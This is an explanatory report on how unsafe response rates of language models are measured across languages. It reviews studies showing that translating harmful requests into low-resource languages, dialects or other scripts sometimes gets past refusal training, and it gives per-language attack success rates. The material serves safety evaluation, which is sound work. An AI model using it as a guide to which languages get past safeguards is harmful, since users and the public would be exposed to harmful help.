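# Unsafe response rates of frontier language models in non-English languages, and how to measure them

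## What an unsafe response rate is and why language affects it

The unsafe response rate of a language model is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful help. Harmful requests include requests for instructions on making a weapon, committing fraud or self-harming. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) publish these rates at release, and outside researchers publish their own. For years most of this testing was in English. Since 2023 researchers have tested models with the same requests in many other languages and reported rates from near zero to over 40 percent.

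Some developers report a harmless response rate, which is one minus the unsafe response rate. Many papers call the unsafe response rate an attack success rate, usually when the prompts are adversarial, meaning harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. A direct request states the harmful aim plainly. The language gap is the unsafe response rate in a given language minus the rate in English on matched prompts.

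### Four choices behind one number

The arithmetic is a simple fraction:

unsafe response rate = harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response ÷ all harmful prompts in the test

To measure an unsafe response rate, an evaluator has to choose a set of prompts, a model in a particular configuration, how many responses to collect for each prompt and how to combine them, and a grader (the person or model that labels each response safe or unsafe) with a rule to apply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out this structure formally. It treats a published rate as an estimate of the probability that the model gives harmful help across some wider population of harmful requests. The four choices determine which probability the test estimates and how well it does so.

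Prompt sets labelled "harmful" can include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read 160 such prompts from an earlier comparison of attack methods and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers the harmless prompts is scored as less safe, even though its answers give no harmful help.

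The same model can also behave differently depending on its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), its temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is) and any filter around it. Filters can also work better in some languages than in others. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its filter, Llama Guard 3, cut policy-violating responses from the largest Llama 3 model by 86 percent in English, but by 51 percent in Thai and 48 percent in Italian.

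Chance affects the rate because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and help on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received different labels on different attempts. An evaluator who collects several responses per prompt must decide how to combine them, and this decision can outweigh other influences on the rate. The earlier comparison took one response to each of the 160 prompts from a small Llama 2 model and found a rate of 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 responses per prompt from the same model at a high temperature, counted a prompt as unsafe if any of the 50 was, and got 83 percent. They used a different grader but expected the two graders to agree on most responses.

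Graders make errors, but even a perfect grader needs a rule for which responses count as unsafe. A strict rule may count a vague or partial answer as unsafe when a lenient rule would not.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator has 200 harmful prompts in English and a careful translation of each into a second language, language B. The evaluator collects one response to each prompt in each language.

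| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 4 | 18 |
| Refusal | 190 | 140 |
| Neither (incoherent, off the point or harmless) | 6 | 42 |
| **Unsafe response rate** | 2% | 9% |
| **Harmless response rate** | 98% | 91% |
| **Refusal rate** | 95% | 70% |

The language gap is 7 percentage points. In language B, 9 percent of the responses were harmful, but a reader who saw only the refusal rates might think 30 percent were.

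Changing one of the evaluator's choices at a time shows how each affects the rate. If 10 of the 42 "neither" responses in language B contain some usable information along with warnings, a stricter rule would count them as unsafe, and the rate would rise to 28 out of 200, or 14 percent.

The rate also changes if an evaluation keeps the original rule but collects five responses per prompt, counting a prompt as unsafe if any of the five gives harmful help. Suppose that in language B, 14 prompts get harmful help every time, 40 get it one time in ten, and the rest never do. With one response per prompt, the expected count is 14 + 4 = 18, as in the table. With five, each of the 40 uncertain prompts has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41 percent, of getting at least one harmful answer, so the expected count rises to about 30 and the rate to 15 percent. If English has 2 prompts that always get harmful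 help and 20 that get it one time in ten, its rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. The same model now shows a language gap of 10 points instead of 7.

### Refusal training and its uneven transfer

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents in many languages, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of those languages. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests. Refusal training comes afterwards. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or give it two responses to the same request and adjust it to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They hope the model learns a general habit and will also refuse harmful requests that it never saw in training.

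That hope is harder to sustain across languages because pre-training and safety training use different mixtures of text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, pointed out that models gain their multilingual ability in pre-training, while safety training has mostly been in English. A model may therefore be able to read and answer a request in Bengali even though its safety training included few or no Bengali refusals. Developers' own reports suggest that safety training mostly in English was common until recently. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at leading models that came with a technical report. Twenty of them supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

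In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran something close to a controlled test of how much refusal training in English alone carries over to other languages. They started with versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from which other developers had deliberately removed the refusal behaviour. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 81 percent of harmful prompts in English and to an average of 69 percent in six European languages with less training text, including Slovenian and Latvian. After refusal training in English only, the rate fell below 0.1 percent in English and to an average of 9 percent in the other six languages, with Slovenian still near 20 percent. With training in all twelve of the study's languages, the average for those six fell to 0.8 percent.

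So most of the habit carried over, but not all of it. The twelve-language training set was also twelve times as large, which could explain part of its advantage. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, since a set six times as large as the English one, drawn from six well-resourced languages, still left a rate of 5 percent in the other six. The pattern did not hold for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, which had a lower rate in those six languages after English-only training (3.3 percent) than after training in all twelve (6.0 percent). That model also often stopped replying in the language of the prompt, so its low rate is harder to interpret.

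Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that models that fail to refuse harmful requests in less familiar languages can often still tell that the requests are harmful. They tested three small open models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 88 percent in the languages with the most text to 44 percent in those with the least. They then measured the average difference between the models' internal numbers for harmful and harmless prompts in well-resourced languages, and used it to score every prompt. In the poorly resourced languages, harmful prompts still mostly scored above harmless ones, but their scores were lower overall and fell short of the range associated with refusal. Artificially raising the scores restored many of the missing refusals but not all, so weak recognition may still explain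 part of the problem.

The effect of language on the unsafe response rate depends heavily on the model. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built variants of 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. The open model Olmo 3.1 gave no unsafe responses to the English originals but 13.7 percent to the translated versions. Qwen3.5 stayed at or below half a percent in both. Llama 3.3 had a higher rate on the English originals (13.0 percent) than on the translations (5.3 percent). They also gave several smaller models extra safety training in many languages, and the models improved nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in those within it. Refusal can therefore carry over between languages, but a model's English rate is a poor guide to whether it has.

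### High-resource and low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, and a high-resource language is one with plenty. The number of speakers does not determine how much text is available. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists speaker numbers beside a standard scale of language resources that runs from 0 (least) to 5 (most). Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, is in class 2. Belarusian, with about 5 million, is in class 3, and Polish, with 40 million, is in class 4.

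Researchers classify languages as high- or low-resource in at least two ways. Deng and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for training text. A share above 1 percent makes a language high-resource, 0.1 to 1 percent medium-resource, and anything less low-resource. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, instead use the 0-to-5 scale, which is based on how much raw text and how much text annotated for research a language has.

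Classifications of the same language sometimes differ. Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers according to Deng and colleagues, is low-resource in their study and mid-resource in that of Yong, Menghini and Bach. Hindi is medium-resource by Common Crawl share and high-resource on the other scale. Aziz and colleagues class Polish as high-resource, while Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compare only European languages, class it as low-resource. An average for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the languages it includes.

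### The first measurements

Several groups published multilingual tests within weeks of one another in 2023. The best-known figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach, who machine-translated 520 direct requests into twelve languages and put them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They reported a 79 percent success rate in low-resource languages, against less than 1 percent in English. The 79 percent counts a request as successful if it drew harmful help in at least one of four languages. The individual rates were 53 percent in Zulu, 43 percent in Scots Gaelic, 29 percent in Hmong and 16 percent in Guarani, an average of 35 percent. The English figure comes from only one attempt per request. The fairer comparison is with the high-resource group of Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi, which reached 11 percent on the same any-of-four basis, still far below 79 percent.

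Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 English prompts into nine languages, a set they named MultiJail. On direct requests, GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 10.2 percent of prompts in low-resource languages and 3.6 percent in high-resource ones, while ChatGPT did so for 14.9 and 4.3 percent. They concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful output. Rates also varied widely among low-resource languages. ChatGPT's was 28 percent in Bengali but only 8 percent in Swahili, the same as in high-resource Vietnamese. When the researchers added an adversarial instruction to the same prompts, GPT-4's average unsafe response rate across the nine languages rose from 6 to 41 percent. A third study, *All Languages Matter* (2023), tested four models and found all of them less safe outside English.

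Developers have long since replaced these models, and later measurements, including a repeat of MultiJail on recent models, gave different results. The two GPT-4 studies are still worth comparing because both used the same version of the model at temperature zero.

| Unsafe response rate of GPT-4, direct requests | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
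| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Headline figure for low-resource languages | 79.0% (any of four) | 10.2% (average of three) |

The two studies used different prompts, translators and graders, but their rates are mostly close in the languages they both covered. Their headline figures are far apart because they cover entirely different languages, and because one counts success in any language while the other is an average. A reader who saw only the headline figures could easily conclude that one study had tested a much more dangerous model.

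Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is sound only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. When two reports publish different rates for current models, in any language, the difference may come from the models or from how the rates were measured.

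## What independent tests of frontier models have found

Outside researchers disagree about whether recent models are still less safe in languages other than English. In some tests the difference between languages has almost disappeared for the leading models, and a few models do worse in English. In the test that covered the most languages, the models gave harmful help in other languages to 22 to 44 percent of the prompts they had answered safely in English.

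### MultiJail repeated on newer models

Researchers still cite the 2023 finding that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to draw harmful output. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for instance, cites it as evidence that safety training does not carry over between languages. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) checked whether the finding holds for newer models in a side experiment, which appears in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS*, their larger study of Korean and English prompts. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, and at the Korea AI Safety Institute.

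One test put the 315 MultiJail prompts to 13 models in ten languages and collected 81,900 responses, which comes to two responses per prompt from each model in each language. The original MultiJail study used both direct and adversarial versions of the prompts. The appendix does not specify whether the two responses came from one version of each kind or from two attempts at the same direct request. It also does not identify the grader.

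Lee and colleagues sorted the languages into three tiers: high-resource (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Across all 13 models, the unsafe response rate was 24.5 percent in the low-resource tier and 22.2 percent in the high-resource tier. The table gives the difference for each model. This difference is not quite a language gap, because the high-resource tier includes three languages besides English.

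| Model | Developer | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
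| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |

The original study found differences of 6.6 points for GPT-4 and 10.6 for ChatGPT on direct requests. Nine of the 13 newer models have differences within 1.5 points of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 1,890 responses in the low-resource languages, and one more unsafe response among them would change its unsafe response rate there by more than its entire difference.

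Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 still show a clear gap. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases of 2025 and 2026, but three small ones, EXAONE 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024. Without those three, the average difference falls from 2.6 points to 0.6. Without Mistral Large 3 as well, the average for the remaining nine is slightly below zero. The claim that the gap has largely closed therefore holds for most of the large models tested, but not all.

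Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came within one point of zero, but they report 2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Their significance tests are also hard to follow, so the sizes of the differences are more useful here. They report that the overall difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). But the two tiers contain about 57,000 responses, and with that many, a plain chi-squared test would find a 2.3-point difference highly significant. The plain test would overstate the evidence because responses to the same prompt are not independent, but the reported p-value looks more like the result of a test on about 2,000 responses. They also mark the differences for Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3 as statistically significant, but not the much larger one for Llama 3.1.

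The small differences between tiers also don't show how often a model gives harmful help. The average rate was above 20 percent in both tiers, and a model that helps with a fifth of harmful requests in every language has no gap. An average of three languages can also hide a problem in one of them, as it did for ChatGPT in the original study. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so some developers may have trained their models on its prompts or on similar ones.

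### A larger test with the same prompts

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) used MultiJail on a much larger scale, testing 61 configurations of models from five closed families (models that their developers offer only as a service) in ten languages. The test produced 1.9 million responses, about ten per prompt from each configuration in each language.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 (over a third) were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so the negative figures in the smaller test are unlikely to be a quirk of a few models. Lee and colleagues, who discuss this study alongside their own, attribute part of the reversal to weaker models that lack the ability to give a harmful answer in low-resource languages, so it does not always reflect better safety training.

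The study's main purpose was to separate several causes that a plain unsafe response rate lumps together. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where statisticians use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models take the place of the students, the prompts take the place of the questions, and a safe response counts as a right answer. Koyejo estimated four quantities:

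- how robust a model's safety is, whatever the language
- how hard a prompt is to handle safely, whatever the language
- how much difficulty a language causes across all prompts
- how much extra risk a particular prompt carries in a particular language

The fourth quantity is the most informative about where gaps remain, because a model can have a small average gap and still fail on certain prompts in certain languages. High values clustered in lower-resource languages and in prompts about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, explain several of the worst outliers, but across the whole set, translation quality had little correlation with the extra risk.

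Responses to the same prompt also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. A test that takes one response per prompt will therefore tend to give less stable results in these languages, where evaluators most need reliable ones.

To check the method, the study measured how well its estimates predicted which responses would be unsafe. The score used (AUC) is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen unsafe response as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimates scored 0.94, and 0.875 for a language left out of the fitting. Predictions from plain rates failed for the left-out language. This suggests that the effects of language are somewhat predictable, even though they differ in direction.

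### Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese

Unsafe response rates can also differ between languages with plentiful text. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Its prompts cover 335 categories of risk drawn from government regulations and policies. Each category has one direct and one adversarial prompt, for a total of 670 prompts per language and 2,680 in all. One language model wrote the prompts and another translated them.

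GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts and graded the responses. It gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive response and 0 for full compliance, and the published score is the average. A higher score means a safer model, but the score is closer to a refusal rate than to a harmless response rate, because the scale has no separate category for harmless answers that aren't refusals. Different changes in the responses can also produce the same change in score. A drop of 0.12 could mean that 12 in 100 responses changed from refusals to full compliance, or that 24 in 100 changed from refusals to partial or evasive responses.

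Naphade and colleagues compare each model's English score with its score on all four languages. The four-language score includes the English prompts, so the comparison understates the difference between English and the other three languages. The last column below excludes the English prompts. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published scores.

| Model | English | All four languages | The three other languages |
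|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
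| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect scores because filters on the developers' services blocked every prompt before it reached either model. Unlike the other models' scores, theirs therefore don't measure how the models themselves would have responded. The filters blocked even the prompts asking for advice in heavily regulated industries, a category in which several other models complied with nearly every prompt. Filters that strict may also block many harmless requests, but Naphade and colleagues did not measure this.

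Of the other 12 models, seven scored lower on the full set than in English, three scored higher and two did not change. The average drop was 0.03. With 670 English prompts, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.04, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B stand out clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other three languages.

Changing the prompts affected scores more than changing the language. Naphade and colleagues also ran the 2024 version of the benchmark in English with the same grader. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 on the old prompts and 0.49 on the new ones, and Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Rewriting the English prompts therefore lowered both scores by about 0.2, which is more than any model's score changed between languages.

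In the MultiJail repeat, Qwen 3 was slightly safer in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource one. Here it was less safe in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese than in English. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different languages, prompts and scoring, but generalizing about the model from either one alone would be a mistake.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a large problem remains. It tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its main measure is the bypass rate, which is how often a model responds unsafely to translated prompts that it answered safely in English. For example, if a model answered 196 of 200 prompts safely in English but gave harmful help with 16 of those 196 in Zulu, its bypass rate for Zulu would be about 8 percent.

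Averaged over the 78 languages, bypass rates ranged from 21.9 percent for the least affected model to 44.4 percent for the most affected. A bypass rate can be high even where the language gap is zero, because it leaves out prompts that drew unsafe responses in English but safe ones in translation.

The study comes from Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the result. Migone is its vice-president of research and innovation (Welo Data, 2026). The company announced what is almost certainly the same study in November 2025, with the same numbers of models and languages (Welo Data, 2025). If so, the models date from 2025 or earlier. The company does not name the models in its announcements, so the results cannot be checked against other tests of the same models.

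For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took harmful, controversial and safe prompts from five existing collections, including MultiJail, and translated them with commercial machine translation. People reviewed some of the translations. An automated grader then labelled about 210,000 responses, which is roughly 266 prompts per language for each model. The company reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure, and it does not say how many of the prompts were safe.

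That account also gives ordinary differences in the unsafe response rate, which are easier to compare with other studies. The company sorted the models into four groups:

| Group | Rise from English to low-resource languages | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected | 20 to 25 points | Safe in English, much less so elsewhere |
| Moderate | About 15 points | Some models also have high rates overall |
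| Small | 6 to 9 points | Weaker safety in every language |
| Flat | Under 6 points | High unsafe rates in every language |

None of the four groups has both a low unsafe rate and a small rise. But in the MultiJail repeat, the unsafe rates of eight of the ten large models rose by less than one point or not at all. This is the sharpest disagreement between the two studies. Their different measures can't explain it, because both sets of figures are simple differences between rates.

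Some of the largest differences between languages were in categories the models handled best in English. For hate and discrimination, the unsafe response rate was below 10 percent in English but 40 to 50 percent in several low-resource languages.

Risk also varied with language family. The odds of an unsafe response were 60 to 90 percent higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. The percentage increase in the rate itself is smaller. For example, if the Indo-European rate were 30 percent, the rate in the other two families would be 41 to 45 percent. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference.

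Migone cautions that the language families that looked riskiest across all the models overlapped with those in which the machine translation tended to produce broken text. The ranking of families may therefore partly reflect bad prompts. The variation between models remained after every statistical control, with some models having more trouble than others with the same families. This supports the view that models differ in how well their safety carries over to other languages, but it is weaker evidence that any particular family is dangerous.

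The ranking of the models is no more reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same responses under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, so a buyer could not use the study to choose the safest one.

### Results from particular regions

In a smaller test, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found single translated prompts ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans and three Niger-Congo languages (isiZulu, isiXhosa and Kiswahili). This result is closer to the MultiJail repeat than to the 79-language study, and far from GPT-4's high unsafe response rate in Zulu in 2023.

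*IndicSafe* (2026) found higher unsafe rates in South Asian languages. It tested each of ten models on 6,000 prompts with local cultural content, spread over 12 Indic languages. It classed 50.5 percent of the 60,000 responses as safe, 18.7 percent as unsafe, 18.4 percent as refusals and 12.4 percent as ambiguous. The unsafe share was 49.5 percent for a Qwen model, 45.5 percent for a Mistral model and 20.7 percent for GPT-4o. These figures are not comparisons with English, so they do not show that the models were less safe in Indic languages than in English. They do show that a rate above 40 percent can be due to the model as easily as the language.

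In one comparison of open models, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo, Gemma and two versions of the Swiss model Apertus gave unsafe responses to translated prompts 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. They also checked whether models with low unsafe rates were refusing harmless requests too. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused 32 to 45 percent of the harmless prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B had a low unsafe rate on one standard prompt set without refusing harmless prompts so often.

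### How the main studies differ

The three main comparisons differ in nearly every choice that an evaluator makes.

| | Lee and colleagues (MultiJail repeat) | Naphade and colleagues | Migone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Languages** | English and nine others, three of them low-resource | English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese | English and 78 low-resource languages |
| **Prompts** | 315, public since 2023 | 670 per language, newly written by a model | About 266 per language, from five public collections |
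| **Translation** | Native speakers | A language model, with a second model checking | Commercial machine translation, with some human review |
| **Grader** | Not named | GPT-5.4-mini | An automated grader |
| **Models** | 13, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 14, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 | Ten, not named in the company's announcements |
| **Comparison** | Low-resource tier against a high-resource tier that includes English | English against all four languages together | Prompts answered safely in English, before and after translation |
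| **Result** | Differences from −1.5 to +17.4 points | Score changes from −0.12 to +0.03 | Bypass rates from 21.9 to 44.4 percent |

Migone used MultiJail prompts, as did Lee and colleagues, but the translations differed and Migone added prompts from four other collections. Neither study included Spanish, Japanese or Portuguese. The newest models in the table are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but filters blocked every prompt before these models could respond. Developers have released newer models since.

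## Which languages, dialects and scripts a claim covers

Researchers use the word "multilingual" for tests that cover very different numbers of languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* covers four, Anthropic's own safety tests cover seven, *IndicSafe* covers 12, and Migone's study covers 79. A low unsafe response rate applies only to the languages tested, and a label such as "Arabic" or "Hindi" may stand for one way of writing the language or several.

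### How the list changes the result

Yong and colleagues' survey of safety research reprints the per-language results from *All Languages Matter*. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 percent harmless responses across ten languages. Its average across English, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Spanish was 89 percent, while its rates in the other four languages were 60 percent in Japanese, 43 in Arabic, 37 in Hindi and 18 in Bengali. An evaluator who tested only the first six languages would have reported a figure that was accurate for those languages but far too high for Bengali.

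The ranking of models can also depend on whether they are compared by their average rate or by the rate in their worst language. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (86 against 82 percent) but a lower rate in its worst language (63 against 70 percent). Yong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the worst language's rate as well as the average. This helps, but adding languages to a test can lower the worst rate and never raise it, so the worst of ten languages is not comparable with the worst of four.

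*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten tool-calling models in seven languages. When the models answered harmful requests without calling a tool, 2.0 percent of the responses were harmful. But the rate for Gemma-4-31B ranged from 1.7 to 24.5 percent depending on the language. The highest rate was in Igbo, so the test would have missed it if Igbo had been left out.

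Some publications do not name the languages they studied. A survey by Yong and colleagues found that just over half of English-only safety papers never mention that they studied English, while every multilingual paper named its languages. A published list can also omit languages that people use with a model. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives adversarial test results for eight languages, but other developers have since adapted the model for additional languages, such as Indonesian.

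### Language, dialect, script and mixing

A list of languages can leave out three other kinds of variation, described below, that change only the form of a request.

- **Language.** A request in Yoruba shares little vocabulary or grammar with the same request in English, and the model has probably seen far fewer refusals in Yoruba.
- **Dialect or regional variety.** Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic share much of their vocabulary with the standard language, but everyday words often differ, and written training text leans towards the standard.
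- **Script.** Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters (romanised Hindi) instead of the Devanagari script. The words are the same, but a model reads text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, and the two spellings produce different tokens. A habit of refusing learned from one spelling may not carry over to the other.
- **Mixing.** Many people combine languages within one message, so a coverage list should specify whether the test included such messages.

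The boundaries between languages are not always clear. Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, the everyday speech of many Singaporeans, take much of their vocabulary from English, so a careless evaluator could classify either as English. Many tests list only "Chinese", so it is unclear whether they cover Cantonese as well as Mandarin.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on which of two languages from the same country an evaluator picks. The researchers tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Of their 400 English prompts, they adapted 172 from existing collections to Nigerian settings and wrote the other 228. The prompts cover hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They are direct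 requests, although the researchers call them adversarial. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin from scratch.

Two native speakers of each language independently labelled a sample of 2,160 responses, 120 for each model in each language, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives percentages of all prompts in the sample.

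| Model | Refusal rate: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Unsafe response rate: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47 | 1 | 37 | 18 | 41 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 36 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 27 | 13 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 8 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 67 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 25 | 48 |
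| **Average** | 36 | 10 | 30 | 26 | 19 | 31 |

GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell from 47 percent in English to 1 percent in Yoruba, and its unsafe response rate more than doubled. Three of the other models refused no Yoruba prompts. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar rates in all three languages.

Anyanwu and colleagues found that four of the six attack success rates rose in Nigerian Pidgin, while in Yoruba two rose and four fell, although refusals had almost disappeared. Their summary that rates rose for most models in the Nigerian languages therefore holds for Pidgin but not for Yoruba. The Yoruba rates fell apparently because several models could not follow the prompts. Annotators judged that Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 each understood just 8 percent of the prompts in Yoruba, compared with 87 and 50 percent in Pidgin. A model has to understand a request before it can help with it, so the models gave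 more harmful answers on average in Pidgin, which is closer to English.

The comprehension figures are less reliable for comparing one model with another. The annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. They may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand, but if so, they treated Gemini differently, since it refused 69 percent of English prompts and still scored 98 percent on comprehension.

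With 120 responses per cell, GPT-4o Mini's 23-point rise in Yoruba is too large to attribute to chance, but Llama 3.1's 12-point rise in Pidgin is borderline. The samples had the same mix of harm categories in each language but not necessarily the same prompts, so these differences only approximate the effect of language.

Most of the six models date from 2024, and none is a frontier model as of late 2026, so the study can't show how often a Yoruba speaker would get harmful help today. The MultiJail repeat tested much newer models and found small gaps for most of them, but it included neither Yoruba nor Pidgin. A small gap in Swahili is weak evidence about Yoruba, so the two studies together don't establish the current rate either.

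### Arabic dialects and Singlish

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing and a regional variety for most everyday conversation. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference by putting the same 8,270 harmful prompts into the standard language and five regional varieties. Its main results cover three models built primarily for Arabic. The unsafe response rates below weight 11 categories of harm equally and count debatable responses as unsafe.

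| Model | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 25.9% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

Karnak was less safe in all five regional varieties than in standard Arabic, by 2.6 to 5.1 points. Fanar's safety fell by less, and ALLaM's average change was small enough to be due to chance. A test in standard Arabic alone would have ranked the three models correctly but would not have shown which of them got worse in dialect.

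They also tested Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model. Its overall unsafe response rate rose from 1.4 percent in standard Arabic to between 2.5 and 3.6 percent in the regional varieties, with Moroccan the highest. The increase was much larger in one category, intellectual property, where the rate rose from 3 percent to between 18 and 33 percent.

These figures are less certain because a language model wrote the regional versions and native speakers audited 120 translations, all Egyptian. The size of the shift also depends on the grader. A second automated grader put Qwen 3.8 at about 1 percent in every variety, but it had caught only 7 percent of the responses that human reviewers labelled unsafe.

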